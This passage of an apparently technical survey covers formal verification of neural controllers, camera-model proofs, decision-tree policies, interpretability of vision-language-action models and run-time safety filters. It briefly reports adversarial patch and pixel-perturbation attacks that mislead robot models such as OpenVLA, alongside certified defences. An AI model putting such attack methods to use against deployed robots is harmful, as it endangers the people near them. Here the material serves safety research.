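A strong argument for model-based proofs is that they replace an open-ended question about a network with a short list of physical quantities that engineers can measure on the real machine, such as the weakest braking, the longest delay and the largest sensor error. But the list covers only what the model contains. If the brakes weaken as they heat up and the equations leave out temperature, the proof will account for the weakening only if someone thinks to make the bound on the road surface wide enough to cover it.

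Measurement errors need a similar margin. Suppose the radar can be wrong by 2 metres and reports a gap of 52 metres when the true gap is 50. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the barrier condition requires braking of 2 metres per second squared at the reported gap and 2.5 at the true one. A network that brakes only as hard as the reported gap requires will brake too gently. The auditor can require the network to brake, at every reported gap, as hard as the condition requires for a gap 2 metres shorter. This works for a radar with a known maximum error, but it is hard to state how far a camera image may differ from the expected one.

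Human behaviour is the hardest part of the plant to model. In the ARCH-COMP version of vertical collision avoidance, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The tools could not follow all the combinations efficiently, so they used either only the middle acceleration or only the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For one starting climb rate, the system is safe with the middle acceleration and unsafe with the other. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruding aircraft climb or descend, they also found failures in the two networks they had proved safe against an intruder in level flight.

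A proof that covers everything another driver might do may hold only for a controller that drives in a way nobody would accept. If the car in front could stop instantly, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared would have to stay 90 metres behind it, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. Proving that a shorter gap is safe requires assuming a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, and the proof then doesn't cover cases where that car stops faster, such as when it hits a wall.

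## Proofs for controllers that act on camera images

The proofs in the previous section assume that the policy receives the state itself, such as the gap to the car ahead. A policy with a camera receives an image, while the specification still concerns positions and speeds. "The aircraft stays on the runway" limits the aircraft's position, and no single pixel corresponds to that position. To connect the two, a proof needs a function g that gives the image for each state:

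x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(g(x(t), z(t)))).

Here f is the plant, π is the policy, and z stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and dirt on the lens. Nobody can write down g for a real camera on a real road, so researchers replace it with a simpler function or bound the error that the camera introduces.

### Why a box of pixels does not describe a change in the scene

The local robustness proofs described earlier let every pixel of one photograph vary within a small range. Suppose one row of the photograph shows a dark road, with value 0, and a lane marking one pixel wide, with value 1. As the car drifts, the marking appears in the third, fourth or fifth pixel. The smallest box (a set with one range per pixel) that contains all three images lets each of these pixels take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The box therefore includes a row with no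 marking. A controller that steers by the marking can't steer correctly from that row, so the proof fails because of an image that the car's camera never produces.

Changes in viewpoint make proofs about these controllers harder. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that giving each pixel a range wide enough to cover those changes would make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

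Weather has a similar effect. When a cloud covers the sun, all the pixels darken together, perhaps by a fifth. A box that lets each pixel change independently by a fifth includes this darkening, but it also includes patterns an attacker could design to mislead the network. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites tests on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in which changes of at most 6% of the brightness range cut its success on simulated tasks from 95% to under 5%. A proof over the one-fifth box would fail for this model even if clouds did it no harm. Traffic is harder still, because a lorry that pulls into view replaces a block of pixels with unrelated ones.

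A much narrower box of pixel values may allow a proof, but it excludes the image the same camera would take from half a metre to the left.

### A generative network in place of the camera

The first studies to include a learned model of the camera in the control loop looked at a taxiing aircraft. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analysed a network that steers a Cessna 208B down a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed formula turns these into a steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ.

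To replace the camera, the team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training images. Here the generator takes p, θ and two latent variables between −1 and 1, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The team trained the GAN on 10,000 flight simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

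The team joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs and one output, the steering angle. They then divided the range of p and θ into small cells. For each cell, a network verifier computed the range of steering angles that the controller could output for any values of the latent variables, and the team used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no sequence of cells starting from it leads off the runway. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and comes close to the centreline within a few seconds, for every image that the generator can produce.

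To make the proof possible, the team reduced the original images from 200 by 360 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 by 16 grey pixels (128 numbers), according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The verifier could not handle the original generator, which imitates a flight simulator, so the team trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, and the proof is about that smaller network.

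The 2024 work analysed several steps of the loop together, which reduces the error that builds up between steps. It also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for an obstacle. Its method left 38% of starting states unresolved with greyscale images and gave no result for colour images.

### Removing the random inputs, or giving them a meaning

A weakness of the GAN approach is that its latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a given range covers. A wide range also makes the verifier check images that the camera never takes.

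In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their camera model produces exactly one 96 by 96 greyscale image for each state. To find which pixels affect the controller's action, the team covered patches of each image and measured how much the action changed. Training gives those pixels more weight and also penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one.

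The team tested the model on a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, and on three standard control exercises, including CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a cart. With the same verifier, the bounds on how well each run met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

Each proof covers 20 steps, which is 2 seconds for the car and 0.4 seconds for CartPole. The car starts 6 to 8 metres behind the stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and must end within 3.5 metres of it without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computing, 56% of the car's starting states were still undecided, compared with 8% for CartPole. Most of the looseness came from the camera model and controller, which accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width on average, depending on the system, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

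A model with one image per state is easier to verify because it omits z. But the proof does not cover the image the real car's camera records when the car reaches the same position at dusk.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the variation in a form an auditor can interpret. Their model also takes latent variables, but each is a physical quantity with a stated range, such as a property of the lighting. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent variables only rescale and shift the brightness of whole layers of the image. The proof allows these variables to change at every step, so it also covers light that flickers between frames.

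The team combined this model with a longer verification procedure. It first uses simulation to search each cell of starting states for a crash. It then computes forwards from the remaining cells, splits them where the bounds are loose, and finally works backwards from the unsafe states. The procedure resolved every cell of the grey braking problem with the older GAN camera, and over 80% of the colour version with the new model. Resolved cells include those where the search found a crash, so neither figure is the share of safe states.

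### Drawing the scene from its parts

Estornell and colleagues describe the image as a background with separate objects on top, and give each object a rule for how it moves with the state, instead of using a learned camera model. In Acrobot, for example, a standard exercise with two linked arms, the first arm's picture rotates by the joint angle θ₁. The second arm's picture rotates by θ₂ and then shifts to the end of the first arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm in pixels.

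Each object also has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. For one object, every pixel is

α × object + (1 − α) × background.

An existing tool bounds each object's pixels and mask by linear functions of the angles. The verifier combines these bounds, then passes them through the controller and the equations of motion. Because the bounds depend on the angles, they keep much of the relationship between neighbouring pixels that would be lost if each pixel had its own fixed range.

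The method handled colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels (30,000 numbers) on Pendulum, CartPole and Acrobot. It produced useful enclosures of the reachable states for several steps. On CartPole and Acrobot, earlier methods could not produce an enclosure under geometric changes for even one step. At the largest image size, bounding the images took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The enclosures loosened with every step, and for Acrobot they loosened fastest with the largest images.

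An auditor can inspect the premise of such a proof because it consists of a few masks and rotation rules. The three exercises suit the method because their simulators draw flat shapes on a plain background. A street scene is harder to describe this way, because a pedestrian changes shape while walking, casts a shadow and reflects in wet asphalt, and each effect would need its own rule.

### Bounding the camera's error

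Another approach is to measure how wrong the vision system can be and design the controller to tolerate errors of that size. The previous section described this approach for a radar with a known maximum error. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to colour images of 512 by 512 pixels.

A large pretrained vision network turns each image into features, and a small learned function p reduces them to a few numbers. Training makes these numbers close to Cx, a linear function of the state x. The proof then assumes that

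|p(image) − Cx| ≤ b(x).

The bound b depends on the state, because the error grows where something blocks the view. An optimiser chooses a path and the feedback gains around it together, so that every run meets the constraints as long as the assumptions hold. The path can also avoid places where the camera is unreliable. In one test, the simulated car drove around an area that the overhead camera could barely see. This method builds a system with a proof, and it does not apply directly to an image policy that someone else has already trained.

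The team obtained b, the bound on the camera's error, by fitting a curve to measured errors, and the fit allows some outliers. The bound held at 91.4% of 500 random test states when fitted to 50 measurements, and at 99% when fitted to 500. In the car task, which lasted 30 steps (4.5 seconds), 1.6% of 750 simulated runs broke a constraint. No run could have broken one if all the assumptions had held, and the assumption most likely to have failed is the bound on the camera's error. A simulated quadrotor with an onboard camera broke no constraints in 750 runs, and a small wheeled robot broke none in three runs through a real office.

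| Work | System | Image | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | 8 × 16 grey | No limit for staying on the runway | Proved for every image from the generator |
| Geng and colleagues | Braking car | 96 × 96 grey | 20 steps (2 s) | 44% of starting states decided |
| Geng and colleagues | CartPole | 96 × 96 grey | 20 steps (0.4 s) | 92% of starting states decided |
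| Estornell and colleagues | Pendulum, CartPole, Acrobot | Up to 100 × 100 colour | Several steps | Enclosures of the reachable states |
| Leeman and colleagues | Simulated car | 512 × 512 colour | 30 steps (4.5 s) | Safe if the measured error bound holds; 1.6% of runs broke a constraint |

### The camera model as an unproved premise

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover only images that the camera model can produce. If a real image falls outside that set, the proof places no limit on what the controller does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates hold only for the control loop that includes the camera model, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

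These proofs assume, without proving it, that both the equations of motion and the image generator are accurate. Engineers can check the equations with a short list of measurements, but no comparable list shows that an image generator is accurate everywhere.

Katz and colleagues tested their generator by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Small distances are reassuring, but they do not guarantee that the controller will act similarly on both images, as the attacks on OpenVLA show. To turn a distance ε into a guarantee, an auditor would also need a Lipschitz constant L for the controller. The proof could then allow for a disturbance of Lε in the action, but the provable values of L for image networks are usually too large for the proof to succeed.

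Comparing actions directly is more informative. The braking car's controller outputs a command from 0 to 1, and its command for the generated image differed from its command for the real one by 0.025 on average. With the strongest brakes in the test, that changes the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared. This average seems tolerable, but a proof needs the largest difference.

#### Statistical bounds

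One way to handle error in the camera model is to bound it statistically. If the proof shows that the modelled car stays at least a metre from any collision, and the real car stays within a metre of the modelled one in 99% of runs, then the real car is safe in at least 99% of runs. Geng and colleagues list this kind of bound as future work.

Conformal prediction is a simple way to obtain one. The auditor records the error in n trial runs, sorts the errors, and takes the one at position

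k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error in a new run is at most this value with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest error. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or the workings of the network.

The bound holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the trial runs, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. A bound from trial runs on dry summer days therefore does not cover the first snowfall. Since k cannot exceed n, the auditor also needs at least 1/α − 1 trial runs, or 999,999 for a failure probability α of one in a million.

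An error bound that holds for 99% of individual images may not hold for 99% of runs. If misses were independent, a run of 30 images would have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of staying within the bound on every image. Recording the worst error in each run avoids this problem, but each run then provides only one data point.

#### Ignoring irrelevant pixels

The camera model only has to be accurate about the parts of the image that the controller uses. If the controller ignores the sky, errors in the sky are harmless. Training can encourage a controller to ignore irrelevant details. Leeman and colleagues train their vision function to keep information that helps determine the state, because functions trained to reconstruct whole images also retain irrelevant details and lead to looser error bounds. A developer could similarly train a policy by rewarding it for choosing the same action when only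 the background changes.

That reduces the number of things the camera model must get right, but it proves nothing by itself. A network learns to ignore whatever was irrelevant in its training data. If no child ran out from behind a parked van in those data, the network may treat the pixels beside parked vans as background. Covering patches of an image, as Geng and colleagues do, shows which regions affect the controller's action for that image, but those regions can change in the next one.

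Training a camera model on the controller's actions also makes audits harder. When Geng and colleagues gave the actions too much weight, the images became much less accurate while the actions barely improved. The model was then fitting the controller rather than the camera, so an auditor would have to check it again after every update to the controller.

### The gap to today's large models

Geng and colleagues verified a controller with about 37,000 parameters. OpenVLA has 7 billion, about 190,000 times as many. It also has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the image classifier from the verification competition.

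Input sizes show a similar gap. The largest images in the geometric proofs contain 30,000 numbers. A driving network that reads one colour camera at its full resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels receives 6.2 million numbers per frame, about 200 times as many, and a car usually has several cameras.

More computing power alone would not make these proofs possible for vision-language-action models. The models contain transformers, and the best verifiers already have trouble with transformers a hundred-thousandth of OpenVLA's size. There is also no full set of equations for the things a household robot handles, and it is hard to write "put the dishes away safely" as a condition on positions and speeds.

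*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) uses "verification" to mean scoring by a second learned network. The robot's model proposes a batch of actions, and the verifier scores how well each one fits the image and the instruction. Choosing the best-scoring action may improve performance, but it doesn't prove anything about that action.

### What researchers have proved about vision-language-action models

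In 2026, researchers proved some properties of systems containing models that act on camera images, but none of these results shows that a whole model acts safely on the images it receives.

The most general result is the inequality in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, which limits how capable and how resistant to attack any vision-language-action policy can be at the same time. The limit depends only on the task and the attacker. For current models it is very loose, with a slack of about 1,000 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a particular robot is robust.

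*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* shrinks the part of the controller that needs a proof. A large model processes the camera image and sends a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network that chooses the final action. The small network has two layers of 32 units and also receives readings from a simple sensor, such as 11 lidar distances. The analysis covers every list the large model could send, so it requires no assumption about what that model reads from the image.

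In an indoor navigation task with SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, the analysis certified 91.2% of the small network's input range in about 45 minutes. The certificate comes from an extended version of ε-ProVe, which here guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe. The certificate covers single decisions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. It cannot cover a rule such as "do not put a glass near the edge of the table", because the lidar readings do not show where the glass is.

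*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs about the full models, including OpenVLA and π0, when an attacker places a printed patch in the scene to mislead the robot. The patch may contain anything and may move between decisions, but it must fit inside a square of known size in the image.

The defence covers parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. At each decision, the defence works as follows:

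1. Cover the image with one mask and record the model's action.
2. Add a second mask, trying every mask in the set in turn (including the first one again), and record the action each time.
3. If all these actions are close to the first one, carry out the first action and certify the decision.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the masks added in step 2 must have hidden the patch completely. The attacker cannot have influenced the action the model chose under that mask, so a certified action is always close to one the model would have chosen without the patch. This argument treats the model as a black box, so it works for a model of any size. However, with 64 masks, certifying one decision takes between 65 and 4,160 runs of the model.

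The theorem does not guarantee that the action is safe or that the task succeeds. If the model would knock over a cup without any patch, the defence can certify that action too. Lu and colleagues show that the task succeeds if every run with actions this close to the patch-free ones completes it, but they do not prove that any robot meets this condition. The theorem also does not cover fog or dusk, because they change the whole image.

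The certificate also covers only one run, and nobody can issue it before deployment because it depends on whether every decision in that run passes the check. In simulated tasks with patch attacks, the share of runs that both succeeded and were certified ranged from 62% for π0 to 94% for a fine-tuned OpenVLA. On a real robot arm controlled by the newer π0.5, a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, and three of the ten defended runs succeeded and were certified.

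## Auditing a simpler substitute: readable policies and run-time safety filters

When a network is too large for a useful proof, an auditor can audit something smaller instead. The developer can replace the network with a policy that people and tools can analyse, such as a short set of rules. Or the developer can keep the network and add a simple component that checks each action before it reaches the motors. The auditor then examines that component and makes no claim about the network.

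### Fitting a decision tree to a network

A decision tree picks an action by comparing one quantity at a time with a threshold, as in "is the gap below 30 metres?". Each answer leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which holds an action. Each leaf covers a box of states, so a tree with 50 leaves divides the state space into 50 boxes, each with one action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into such a tree. It works in rounds:

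1. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it visits. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead, because its mistakes lead to states the network would never reach.
2. Query the network for its action in each of these states and add the answers to the data.
3. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual.
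4. Draw a training set in proportion to these weights and fit a new tree to it.

The weight is near zero in states where all actions work about equally well, and large where one wrong action drops the pole or loses the game. The tree therefore uses its few comparisons mainly on the states where mistakes do the most harm. On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes (comparisons and leaves). The same procedure without the weights, an older method called DAgger, needed 7,967 nodes. This advantage may not extend to trees small enough to read, since *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) found no gain from VIPER's sampling at that size.

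A developer can also train a tree directly by reinforcement learning, without first training a neural network policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL, whose trees have about 50 nodes on average after pruning.

### Proofs about trees

Trees are easier to verify because the verifier doesn't need to bound a network's output. When a set of reachable states crosses the edge of a leaf's box, the verifier cuts the set there, and each piece has one known action.

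Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree for a toy version of Pong, and it never missed the ball in their test runs. A solver found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss. After the team added one comparison at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the corrected tree never loses. For a pole balanced on a cart, a tree with a single comparison earned a perfect score, but their proof covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation of the motion.

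*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) found that verification results depended on how many steps were checked. It tested six tree policies, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, that had nearly perfect scores on the same pole-balancing task. All six passed a 10-step check, but none passed a 200-step check, and one could be verified for only 27 steps. Some may have fallen short only because the verifier's bounds were loose or it ran out of memory, but the team found actual failing runs for two of the trees. For one of those two, only 12 of 100 million random starting states led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding one.

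König and colleagues also used the failed proofs to repair trees. Their method traces each violation back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees was provably successful from every starting position. Repair produced a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs. The same process without the traced-back states did so in 46, so most of the gain came from retraining and checking again. In the pole task, repair raised the average number of proved steps from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

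| Tree policy | Size | Score | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes | Perfect, as for the network | Never loses, after a repair |
| Pong from positions, Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 of 21, as for the network | Action unchanged by small input changes at five states |
| Pole on a cart, König and colleagues | 3 to 10 levels | At least 490 of 500 | At least 27 steps, never all 200 |
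| Car in a valley, König and colleagues | Varies | 92 on average after repair | Reaches the goal within 200 steps, in 53 of 60 runs |

### Why the copy has to be the one that ships

The fidelity of a copy is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. Suppose a tree agrees with its network on 99% of decisions and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on 1,000 decisions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to agree on 99.999% of decisions.

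In practice, disagreements between the tree and the network cluster, and many are harmless. But after the first one, the tree and the network are in different states, so a proof about the tree's path no longer covers the network's. In toy Pong, for example, the solver found a failure in the tree that did not occur with the original network, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot know whether the network has failures of its own.

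In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to apply results about decision trees to the neural networks the trees copied. The networks controlled simulated drones that search for targets together on a 20-by-20 grid and exchange messages. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. In a probabilistic analysis, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a 1% limit on the probability of collision, which the analysis put at 0.3%.

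They also derived a worst-case bound for the networks. If the copy fails with probability p, disagrees on a fraction ε of decisions and runs for H steps, the original fails with probability at most

p + H·ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. So they simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone, which helps explain why the collision figures match. But the evidence about the networks now comes from the simulation, which an auditor could have run without building any trees.

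If the developer ships the tree instead, this problem disappears. The network then serves only as a teacher, and the auditor can ignore it.

### What readable policies lose

Deploying a decision tree in place of the network it copies lowers the score little on easy tasks and a lot on some harder ones. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten published networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On tasks such as the car in the valley and a simulated swimmer, the trees scored the same or nearly the same as the networks. On the half-cheetah, the score fell from 8,898 to 5,023, and on the two-legged walker it fell from 3,917 to 1,815. The walker's score also varied widely between runs.

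A larger tree can perform closer to the network it copies. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree scored 4,014 against its network's 4,189, though this network performed much worse than the one Ringer and Tokic copied. The tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a reviewer to follow in their head.

Pruning sometimes shrinks a tree with little loss of performance. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues cut the size of a tree for a problem with 1.5 million states by 90% while losing 1% of the best possible performance. Ringer and Tokic pruned a lunar-lander tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and kept most of its score, but some trees of intermediate size scored much worse than the 32-leaf one. A reviewer therefore can't assume that cutting a branch has a small effect.

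It is also unclear how readable these policies are. Because their trees have about 1,800 comparisons each, Farooq and Iqbal suggest that human auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. *DiPRL* (2026) trains policies as short if-else programs but leaves to future work whether people understand them better. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability and call for user studies.

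### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, language models have become good at writing robot programs directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, one system's programs succeed 98.5% of the time, while the best of nine policies trained on demonstrations succeeds 98.8% of the time. When the objects are moved, the programs' success rate falls to 76.0%, and none of the trained policies exceeds 42.3%. Tasks with a lot of contact were long a weak point. In 2025, a model's code failed every attempt to fold a dress, but on a simulated nut-assembly task, one system's success rate rose from 9% to 100% when its developers switched to a newer language model.

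A reviewer can read such a program and find the line that sets how far to lift a pot. But that line calls a function, usually a neural network, to locate the pot in an image. Many programs also hand difficult movements to a vision-language-action model. The reviewer can then check the order of the steps, but the behaviour within each step is still as hard to audit as before. The transitions between steps can also fail. In one study that the survey describes, a single picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time, but chains of such skills completed on average only 19.5% of the planned steps, largely because each skill left the scene in a state the next one had not been prepared for.

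### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network by studying its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. They usually change some of these activations and watch what the robot does.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for single units whose output points towards particular words in the model's vocabulary. They found groups of units associated with "fast", "slow" and "up" in OpenVLA, although it was trained to output only movements. When they held the "fast" units at a high value, the simulated arm moved 28% further on average than when they did the same to the "slow" units. The difference ranged from negligible to large, depending on how many units they changed and how strongly.

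In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task, then used them to replace its activations while it was looking at a different scene and had a different instruction. When they did this in two layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, the arm's motion resembled the recorded task rather than the requested one 99.6% of the time. The figures for two other models were 52% and 57%. On a real arm, the inserted activations produced the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, while random changes of the same size did so in one of 48.

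The team then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the old activations inserted, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that these layers encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates, which could explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object. But the arm did go to the moved object without the insertion, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model stores its target than of a general inability to find moved objects.

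In the same work, when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could use a model's late layers to identify which type of instruction the model had received, with over 99% accuracy. Finding information inside a network therefore does not show that the information affects what the network does.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced where changes to the instruction take effect inside two models. Both models reacted strongly to swapped directions, such as "left" for "right", and weakly to the name of an object not in the scene. The influential layers differed between the models. A fast approximation of the layer-by-layer test agreed well with the full test for one model but not for π0.5, so an auditor would need to validate the approximation again for each new model.

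These results don't support claims about untested conditions. Each intervention shows that some activations affected the action in the scenes the researchers tried, but other parts of the network may determine the action in a different scene. Simplified reconstructions of the activations are also imperfect. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on a reconstruction that averaged over the steps of an action chunk. The reconstruction preserved over 95% of the variation in the activations, but the success rate fell from 90% to 3%.

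An auditor can use interpretability to decide what to test. For example, if it shows that a model ignores its instruction whenever the scene suggests an obvious task, the auditor can build scenes where the obvious task is the dangerous one.

### Checking actions while the machine runs

A run-time filter limits what a policy can do without auditing the policy itself. An early example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software without risking the machine. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller with a safety proof, and a switch. The switch lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still recover from the state that follows. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

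A shield works with individual actions. It comes from a specification and a model with finitely many states, and blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable. Consider a robot in a corridor that ends at a wall. At each step, it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and then moves that many cells. The specification is never to hit the wall. A program computes the shield by repeatedly removing states:

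1. Remove every state from which all actions hit the wall. At speed 3, these are the states with fewer than 2 cells left, because the robot can only slow to speed 2.
2. Remove every state from which all actions hit the wall or lead to a removed state. With 2 cells left at speed 3, slowing down leaves the robot next to the wall at speed 2, which step 1 removed.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. With 3 cells left at speed 3, the robot can slow down at every step and stop in time, so this state remains.

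The shield permits only slowing down when 3 cells are left, and any action when 10 are left. The guarantee holds for every policy behind the shield, so a developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But König and colleagues note that the shield itself needs a proof and has to stay in the product. The list of states also grows as quickly as the tables for collision avoidance did.

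Collision avoidance has an unusually good fallback, because the table that engineers compressed into the network still exists. Developers of an earlier safety net had proved, box by box, where the network's advice is consistent with the table. A simple switch can find the box that contains the current state, use the network if the proof succeeded there, and otherwise read the advice from the table. The aircraft has to carry the table only for the unproved boxes. If a proof fails because its bounds are loose, the aircraft needs more memory but is no less safe.

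### One filter, step by step

A barrier-function filter handles continuous states without a list. It uses the condition from the proofs about controller and machine together, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink, and enforces it on whatever the network proposes. For the car closing on another at speed v, the margin is h = gap − v²/10, and the condition requires braking of at least

b = 5(1 − h/v)

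metres per second squared.

1. The filter reads the gap and the closing speed. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the margin is 10 metres and the minimum braking 2.5, as in the earlier example.
2. The network proposes an action. If it proposes braking at 4, the filter passes this on unchanged. If it proposes 1, the filter replaces it with 2.5, the nearest permitted value.
3. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 48.0 metres and the closing speed 19.75. The margin has shrunk to 9.0 metres, and the minimum rises to 2.7.

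As long as h is not negative, the formula never requires more than 5, which the brakes can deliver, so the filter always has a permitted action. Because the car holds each command for a tenth of a second, h shrinks slightly faster than the condition allows (to 9.01 instead of 9.05), so a real filter needs a small extra margin.

For a robot with many motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

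minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For most robots, dh/dt is linear in the action u, and a small computer can solve the problem hundreds of times a second. The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1, as above, the car may coast at 20 metres per second until the gap is 60 metres. With α = 0.5, the filter starts braking at 80 metres. A smaller α is therefore more cautious, but it also interferes with more actions that would have been safe.

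### Measured effects of safety checks

SafeHarness surrounds a robot's model with software built around explicit safety constraints. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that in simulated tasks with obstacles, it left the obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for π0.5 on its own. Much of that gap could come from using a different kind of controller. A fairer comparison is between the same agents with and without the surrounding software: they disturbed obstacles in about 8% of episodes with it and 56% to 66% without it. Because some episodes still had collisions, SafeHarness reduces risk but falls far short of guaranteeing safety.

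Failure detectors check for signs that a run is going wrong, such as images unlike the training data or sampled actions that contradict one another, without using a model of the physics. Some use a second model to check from images whether a step has succeeded. These checks can raise performance. BATON, for example, checks a readiness condition before each call to a vision-language-action model and restores the scene if an earlier step has disturbed it. It completed 63.5% of long simulated tasks, compared with 23.1% for a system with the same models but without these checks. On a real arm, the figures were 47.5% and 27.5%.

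The models used to judge whether a robot succeeded make many mistakes. On FailBench, which tests how well detectors judge the success of a manipulation, the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it recognises. If both shares were 77% and a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the detector would catch about 38 failures and raise about 220 false alarms, so roughly six of every seven alarms would be false.

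False alarms also add up within a run. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check would interrupt 63% of otherwise successful runs of 100 checks. Developers can limit false alarms over whole runs of the same kind by using conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. This doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and it may give an unfamiliar failure a normal score.

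### Wrong estimates and unsafe fallbacks

A filter can fail when its measurements are wrong or missing. In the car example, suppose the closing speed is 20 metres per second but the sensors report 18. The computed margin rises from 10 to 17.6 metres and the minimum braking falls from 2.5 to 0.1, so a 10% error in one measurement almost switches the filter off. If the perception system misses the other car altogether, the filter has no gap to compute and permits any action. When the filter and the policy rely on the same camera network, one error in that network can make both fail, so developers often give the filter its own simple sensor, such as a radar or lidar.

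The filter is also limited by what its designers can specify. A margin for the distance to an obstacle is fairly easy to write, but nobody has a formula for whether a robot is about to scald someone with soup. A robot arm can therefore pass every collision check while pouring cleaning fluid into a cooking pot.

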